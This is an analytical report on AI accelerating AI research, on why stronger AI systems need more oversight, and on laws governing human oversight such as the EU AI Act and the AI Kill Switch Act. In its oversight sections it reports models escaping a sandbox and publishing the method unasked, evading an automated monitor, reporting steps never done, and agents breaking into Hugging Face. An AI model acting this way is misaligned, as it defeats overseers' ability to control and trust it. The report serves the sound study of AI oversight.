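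Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company could hire more reviewers or let AI do more of the reviewing. The second option would speed up research by removing a point at which people check it. Some of the bottlenecks that reassure economists are forms of human oversight, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to remove them.

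### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a sudden break. They see AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the economy. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most tasks, would have no immediate effect on the world even if a company built it. Businesses would still have to design useful products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, and governments would have to adapt the law.

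Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world, which depends on the access people allow it. An AI might know enough to replace a medical researcher, but it can't do the job unless society lets it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think society should not do. They conclude that people can keep AI as a tool at any level of capability. They argue that businesses have good reasons not to release AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons.

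Their account of slow adoption fits hospitals and government offices better than it fits AI companies. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. An intelligence explosion would begin in a laboratory that builds such tools, and that laboratory can start using a new tool the same week. The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it assumes that a system stays within the access people gave it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July went beyond theirs.

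Narayanan and Kapoor see bottlenecks in AI research too, including the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to pursue the same popular ideas. But they accept that they could be wrong and that AI might improve itself without limit, and they want early warning systems in case it does.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

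Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. AL5 would require it to find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use, all without a person.

The speed of the change is striking, but the 26 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI-made work and the lack of any standard method. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress, since Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks while people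 still led the few decisive ones.

Tests of agents working alone give some reason to think that invention still needs people. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by the METR researchers Cunningham and Shetty (2026), compares a research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and clears the fruit it can reach. METR then tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent now took a person about 16 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, each working independently from an already highly optimised version, made only small contributions. The test shows how hard it is to improve something that experts have already optimised, but it dates from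 July, and some models inside the laboratories are now stronger.

### How much faster has AI research become?

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again did not find a sustained doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

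A later and more independent figure is higher. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the ratio was 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR included unreleased models, which outsiders could not have included.

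METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reservations. The true ratio could be from 1.3 to 3. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it favours tasks with easily checked answers. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.

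The public also has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be true, but outsiders still cannot check the most important measurement in this debate.

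Staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Code output is a firmer measure, but it is hard to infer research output from it. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

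Amdahl's law helps to reconcile these numbers. An engineer who became 12 times as productive would have to save about 92 per cent of her working time. For the company as a whole to go twice as fast, AI needs to remove only half of the time that research takes. METR's result is therefore what we would expect if AI had become extremely useful at many steps while people still did the rest. It does not show that the steps people still do are about to disappear.

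### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute the "unquestionably". Better AI might find better training methods, which would produce better AI, but each new idea may also be harder to find than the last. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In simplified form, their condition is:

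r × e × c > 1

The first term, r, is how much faster training methods improve when research effort grows faster. They set it at about 1, because research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The last term, c, is how much capability rises when training becomes more efficient. They put it at about 6.5, measuring capability in points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The middle term, e, is how much one extra point of capability adds to research effort. The product of the three terms exceeds 1 only if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point would have to make research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

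To estimate the actual gain per point, the researchers compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which the researchers think is too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to only about 9 per cent per point. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself.

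The calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They had almost no direct evidence for e, and 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the effect was probably rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold. METR's November finding is not conclusive either, because Anthropic kept adding chips during that year, and progress can double in speed while still depending on added chips.

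The disagreement is now mostly about bottlenecks. Experiments may be one, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. AI might also improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and slowly at the rest. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. But in a July note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers said that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In November METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but its view had changed several times during the work and it had little confidence in this conclusion. The blogger thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts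 fully automated AI research less than a year away. The extrapolation may be right, but it assumes that the last steps will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which the bottleneck argument denies.

### Faster invention, invention without people, and loss of control

People on both sides of the debate often treat three claims as one: that AI speeds up invention, that it invents without people, and that people lose the power to correct it. The evidence supports the first claim for AI research, at least at Anthropic, where the best estimate is that AI doubles the pace, with a wide margin of error. There is much less evidence for medicine or manufacturing, where Frey's examples, clinical trials and factory know-how, still take time.

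The evidence does not yet support the claim that AI invents without people. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude worked fully autonomously, and its researchers use the models mainly as assistants. McCandlish reads METR's report as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

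None of these measurements tests whether people are losing the power to correct AI. An index of who does the research does not measure whether a model would accept a correction, or whether anyone would notice that it needed one. A machine might do all the inventing and still stop when people told it to. People might also lose control of a mediocre inventor if they gave it too much access or stopped checking its work. Even if all of Frey's objections are right, people would still need to oversee AI. They would be less likely to run out of things to invent, but a person who supplies know-how the machine lacks may have no authority to stop the project.

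## Why would stronger AI need more oversight?

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a more capable AI system does not need less supervision, even though it usually makes fewer mistakes. In the model's system card, an April 2026 report on its testing, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Anthropic also believed that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

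The company explained this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs, and she can lead them to more remote and dangerous places. The added danger can outweigh the added care. The total risk from an AI system likewise depends on both how often it goes wrong and what people let it do.

### How greater ability can raise the risk

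A stronger system can do more harm with one action because it can succeed at things a weaker one would fail at. In one test, Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview in a sandbox, a secured computer that could reach only a few online services, and told it to try to escape and send a researcher a message. The model got onto the open internet and sent the message. Then, although nobody had asked it to, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. A weaker model with the same tendency to go beyond its instructions would probably have failed to escape.

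People also interrupt a stronger system less, so it takes more actions between reviews. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A typical run lasted about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

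Mistakes accumulate over a long run. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then:

P(no error in n steps) = p^n

*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, gives the example of an agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right and so completes 20 steps without an error only about 36 per cent of the time. The paper treats this calculation as an upper limit on success, because one error can cause others. That is doubtful, since an agent that finds and repairs its own mistakes would do better. Still, the calculation helps explain why a more reliable agent may not produce more reliable work. If the agent's error rate falls to a tenth, so that it gets 99.5 per cent of steps right, but users respond by making each task ten times as long, it completes all 200 steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the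 time.

A larger share of a stronger system's actions may also be irreversible. Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) in software that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of the code. As agents become good enough for finance or medicine, companies will have reason to use them for payments and treatments, which are much harder to reverse.

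A stronger system's work may also be harder for a reviewer to judge. According to the Mythos Preview system card, more capable models often use complex tools in ways an average user would not expect. An early version of the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without alerting an automated monitor. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, and Anthropic noted that the model's competence made such faults harder to spot, though still detectable. People also supervise difficult work less. In the tool-call data, they had some involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

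A stronger system may behave differently when people test it. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that the model was considering, without saying so, whether it was being tested. Such suspicion could make test results misleading, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Anthropic had not applied this new method to earlier models, so the figure does not show that suspicion increases with capability. Tests can also fail for ordinary reasons. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later use. The company blamed the short testing period and the difficulty of imitating very long sessions.

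### Graduated autonomy

The opposing argument is that a system which makes fewer mistakes should need fewer approvals. There is good evidence that newer models often make fewer mistakes. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. Requiring a person to approve every action of such a system would take their attention away from the few actions that matter.

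The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends what it calls graduated autonomy, in which organisations relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar progression, modelled on self-driving cars, that keeps people involved when the risk is high or the situation is ambiguous.

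*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets out rules for moving an agent between levels of autonomy. The agent has a separate level for each skill, and at first it may only observe. A person must authorise it to begin work, and each later promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human decision. If the quality of its work falls, the system demotes it automatically. Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible, because a company could lose its data if a demotion comes too late, while delaying a promotion wastes some staff time.

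Claude Code's users already do something like this informally. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its runs, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

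Trust in one model may not carry over to the next. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged the model's behaviour slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability had improved less than capability. Larger models were generally safer, coped better with changed conditions and estimated their own chances of success more accurately, but they were often less consistent than smaller ones when repeating a task. Consistency matters more when people stop checking each result. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, it has only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

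### One formula and three agents

A single formula can represent both sides of the argument. It is only an illustration, since real companies rarely know all the numbers:

expected loss per day = actions × chance that an action is harmful × share not caught in time × cost of the harm

Greater reliability reduces the chance that an action is harmful, but longer runs, work that is harder to check and wider permissions increase the other three terms. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview similarly separates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful from how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the company's safeguards.

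Suppose the retailer uses three agents. Agent A handles refunds, Agent B pays suppliers, and Agent C updates prices on the website.

| | Actions per day | Harmful actions | Caught in time | Cost of each harm | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | $1,000 | $10 |
| Agent B | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent C | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | None (no review) | $1,000 | $1 |

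Agent B is ten times as reliable as Agent A, yet its expected loss is 5,000 times as high. It takes 100 times as many actions, each harm costs 100 times as much, and reviewers miss five times as large a share of the harmful actions. Agent B takes about one harmful action a day. To bring its expected loss down to $10 a day by better review alone, reviewers would have to catch 99.99 per cent of these actions, missing only one every 27 years. The retailer would do better to limit the damage, for example by capping payments. If a cap reduced the cost of each harm to $1,000, the expected loss would fall to $500 a day with no improvement in review.

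Agent C needs no routine review, because any reviewer would cost more than the $1 a day she could save. But the retailer has to know that the agent is that reliable. It would need to see about 30 million actions without a harmful one to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10 million were harmful, which would take more than eight years at 10,000 actions a day. If the retailer could accept a loss of $10 a day, as it does with Agent A, it would only need to show that fewer than 1 in a million were harmful, which would take 300 days. Both calculations assume that someone would notice any harm, that the work stays the same, and that the agent behaves the same way with and without a reviewer.

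Oversight should depend on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how reliably the agent has done similar work. Capability is an imperfect measure of these factors. Two agents could run on the same model, yet one might need strict limits on its payments while the other could work almost unsupervised.

### Why averages fail for a catastrophe

Expected loss is a good guide when losses are frequent and affordable. Suppose a retailer uses two AI agents. One loses $10 every day, and the other has a 1 in 100 million chance each day of losing $1 billion. Both have an expected loss of $10 a day, but the retailer can treat the first as an ordinary expense, while a single failure of the second would bankrupt it. Averages across many users have a similar weakness. Anthropic found that most of the agent actions it studied were low-risk, but warned that its totals could hide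 a few dangerous uses.

The formula also adds up harms as if each were separate. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that in critical infrastructure a small fault can spread from one network to the next, and that electricity and communications networks often make the damage worse. They argue that AI handles variation like that in its training data but struggles with these cascades and with events nobody had imagined. We can't infer much about such events from a record of harmless days.

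Developers ordinarily improve oversight by learning from failures. For example, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions, and adjusted the training in response. The last-invention argument concerns a more extreme case, in which a superintelligence's failure might leave people no chance to correct it.

If the cost of permanently losing control is treated as infinite, every option with any chance of that outcome has an infinite expected loss, whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. Expected loss therefore cannot be used to rank those options. It makes more sense to limit the total probability of losing control over the whole period. A daily chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 31 per cent over ten years. Keeping the ten-year risk below 1 per cent would require a daily chance below about 1 in 360,000.

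Nobody can measure such a probability by counting past catastrophes, so developers rely on judgement. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview's autonomous actions "very low, but higher than for previous models". In September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after developers disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. These ratings indicate how worried the company is, but they are too vague to show whether the risk is below any particular limit.

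### What should trigger stricter oversight?

Laws and company policies have to specify when extra requirements begin, preferably before any harm occurs. They can base this on a system's capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, or its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it).

Training compute is the easiest measure to check. Developers can estimate it before training starts, in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes European thresholds of this kind. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, as it recently has by one estimate, a developer could match today's model in two years with a ninth of the compute. Training compute also doesn't reflect how people use the finished model, so Agents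 B and C would get the same score if they used the same model.

A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, because it is based on what a system could do if its limits failed. It can also catch a model that became powerful with little compute. However, it relies on tests, which may miss an ability or give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. The threshold also misses weak systems with wide permissions.

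Autonomy is a better guide than capability to how many actions a system will take without review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, not an inevitable result of greater capability. Anthropic's data on Claude Code fit this view, since the longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each better model. Inspectors may be able to assess an agent's autonomy without running it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that connects a model to its tools and controls how it runs.

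Autonomy is a weak trigger for stricter oversight because it indicates little about how much harm a mistake would do. On Anthropic's scales from 1 to 10, agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A rule based on autonomy alone would put the stricter requirements on the reminder agents. Such a rule could also defeat the purpose of a useful system. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe a "human oversight paradox", in which legal demands for human control conflict with the autonomous operation of the AI.

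The area of use, such as medicine, credit or electricity supply, gives a better idea of how much harm a mistake could do. But tasks within one area vary widely, and a hospital's drug doses need closer supervision than its appointment reminders. General-purpose agents also move between areas. A list of sensitive sectors could easily omit AI companies, although Anthropic's risk update is mainly about what a model might do inside the company that developed it, such as altering the results of safety research.

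Some proposals combine triggers. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of AI agents, rates the greatest harm an agent could cause from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. An agent that only looks up information scores 1 for harm, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. The manager responsible for the business assigns the harm score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. Using both harm and autonomy is better than using either alone, although the trading example counts the lack of human confirmation under both. Neither scale accounts for the agent's past reliability.

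For everyday work, a company could also consider an AI system's track record and adjust its approvals as evidence accumulates. That cannot work for a failure that might happen only once, because the evidence would arrive too late. Capability tests and training compute are crude measures, but they are among the few available before a system that could cause such a failure is built or used.

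## What do laws, bills and company policies require?

From December 2027, European law will require a trained person to supervise an AI system that ranks job applicants, however simple the system is, because hiring is on the European Union's list of high-risk uses. Tidying a customer database isn't on that list, so the law won't require anyone to supervise the retailer's database agent, even if the agent runs on GPT-6 Astra.

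Rules for the most powerful models instead depend on the model's capability or training compute, and they apply to the company that trained it. Most of them require tests, published safety plans, incident reports or audits, not a person who watches the model work. Duties to supervise a system depend mostly on how it is used. This rough division fits the main laws already adopted, but it fits two bills in the US Congress less well, since one would make companies keep an off-switch and the other would make them stop development.

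The table shows where the main rules stood in early December 2026. It gives training compute in operations.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must do what | Status | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use in a listed field or a regulated product | Developers design for human oversight; organisations that use the system assign people to it | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 (listed fields) and 2 August 2028 (products) | Mainly national authorities |
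| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | High capability, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Developers test models, reduce risks and report incidents | Law; applies since 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need over $500 million in revenue | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Law; applies since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
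| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Law; applies from 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of training compute and at least $500 million in revenue | Operators keep an off-switch and report incidents | Bill in a House committee | Department of Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Over 10^25 operations (pause); superhuman or catastrophic ability (ban) | Developers stop | Bill in Congress | A new Department of AI |
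| Singapore's framework for agents | Use of AI agents | Organisations limit agents and approve risky actions | Voluntary since January 2026 | Nobody |
| White House accord | Signing it | Six companies use internal and external auditors | Voluntary since September 2026 | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability thresholds | OpenAI adds safeguards | Company policy | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Mainly capability | Anthropic publishes safety plans and risk reports | Company policy since 24 February 2026 | Anthropic |

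### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if people use it in a listed field, such as hiring, credit, education or border control, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Article 14 requires the provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

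Suppose the retailer buys a system that ranks 2,000 applicants for warehouse jobs, and a personnel officer supervises it. Article 14 lists five things the system's design must enable her to do.

She must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. If the provider tested it mainly on people with European qualifications, she needs to know that. Otherwise she may see nothing odd when it ranks every applicant with a non-European diploma near the bottom.

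The officer must be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is probably the weakest of the five requirements, because it concerns what she knows about herself rather than what she does. A provider could point to an on-screen warning and a page in the manual as evidence of compliance, but an officer who had read both might still accept every ranking.

She must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean that an applicant has an 80 per cent chance of staying in the job for a year, or that he ranks above 80 per cent of the other applicants. If most of the applicants are unsuitable, someone who ranks above 80 per cent of them could still be a poor choice.

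The officer must be able to override the system, including by ignoring or reversing its output or deciding not to use it in a particular case. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, an opinion article by McClune (2026), argues that AI systems penalise the person who does this. An employer can also penalise her. If the retailer requires written reasons when she rejects a ranking but not when she accepts one, she will learn to accept them.

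She must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. This is easy for the ranking system, since closing the program harms nobody. It is much harder for a system that controls part of a power grid, because switching it off at the wrong moment could cause a blackout. Its provider has to design a safe state for it to stop in.

Oversight measures must also be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A version of the ranking system that sends out rejections by itself would therefore need closer supervision than one that only produces a list. Capability is not one of these factors, so if the provider switched to a much stronger model and changed nothing else, the clause would require more oversight only if the switch increased the risk.

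The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the buyer to put in place. The Act requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have considerable room to decide how much supervision is enough.

A human on the loop could satisfy Article 14 of the Act if that suits the risk. McClune describes the Act as requiring a human in the loop, but Article 14 generally doesn't require one in the strict sense of that term.

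The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each missed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake, which would make the second check less useful.

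EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A stadium that looks for banned fans would need two people to check each identification, but a border post might not, even though a false identification at a border can have much worse consequences for someone than missing a football game.

### What the organisation using the system must do

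Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them.

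The retailer must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when people follow the instructions. This duty goes further than Article 14, which only requires the provider to make it possible for the personnel officer to stop the system.

McClune complains that nobody says who the person in the loop is, or how to comply with the rule or enforce it. The complaint about the person is fair, because the Act lets the deployer choose. But the complaint about enforcement goes too far, since national authorities will be able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these duties. Still, an inspector can easily check that the retailer has named a trained supervisor, but will find it much harder to check whether she would notice a bad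 ranking.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed both articles shortly before they were due to apply in August 2026. Systems in the listed fields now have until 2 December 2027, and systems in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply eventually. The retailer could therefore use the ranking system for years without being legally required to assign a supervisor, if it bought the system before the deadline and the provider didn't change the design significantly.

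### Agents in ordinary business use

Singapore's guidance fits the retailer's database agent better than the AI Act does. In January 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is separate from the Singapore Consensus on research. It applies to any organisation that uses AI agents.

Under the framework, an organisation should assess the risks before it uses an agent and limit the agent's access to tools and data accordingly. People should remain accountable for what the agent does. The organisation should test the agent before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and train the employees who work with it. The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check periodically that their human oversight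 still works.

Under this guidance, the retailer would limit the agent's login and require checkpoint approval for deletions. The framework's weakness is that it is voluntary, so a retailer could ignore it without breaking any new rule. Ordinary law would still apply, for instance if the agent deleted records that the tax office requires.

The duty again depends on how the AI is used, and it includes supervision by a person. Like Article 14, the framework mentions an agent's autonomy, but the retailer would have to carry out roughly the same checks for a weak model as for a strong one if both had permission to delete tables.

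### Duties that follow the model

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and serve as a base for other companies' products. All developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

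Developers have more duties if a model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, but may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as carrying this risk. Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce their risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice for these duties lists loss of control as a risk that developers should assess.

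These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. They don't require a person to monitor the model while it runs. If a provider builds the retailer's ranking system on such a model, Article 14 applies to that system, and the model's developer must give the provider documentation.

Two American states have passed laws with a similar approach and a higher threshold. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

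New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the state's financial regulator would oversee the developers. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

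Two California bills from 2025 deal with outside checks on AI developers, but neither would require anyone to supervise a system while it runs. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

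Congress has not passed a comparable law, but several members have proposed one. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill of that name, S. 2938, that would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 9925, for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI models.

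The FRONTIER Act could also weaken state rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, published an outline that would keep stronger state protections and displace weaker ones. She had not yet published matching bill text, so it is unclear which version Congress would consider.

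### A legal duty to keep an off-switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill comes closer to human oversight of the system itself. It covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year.

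The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to make rules requiring these companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. Milder measures matter because hospitals or power companies that come to depend on a model could suffer if it suddenly became unavailable.

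The bill would require companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, or concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

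If the department finds that an incident has occurred, it could order the company to take measures up to a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

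The department would have to wait for an incident before giving an order, which seems too late for the kind of failure the last-invention argument describes. But it could sometimes act before anyone is harmed, because a model hiding what it is doing would count as an incident.

The more serious gap is that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were taking part in an internal evaluation and used a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast points out both problems.

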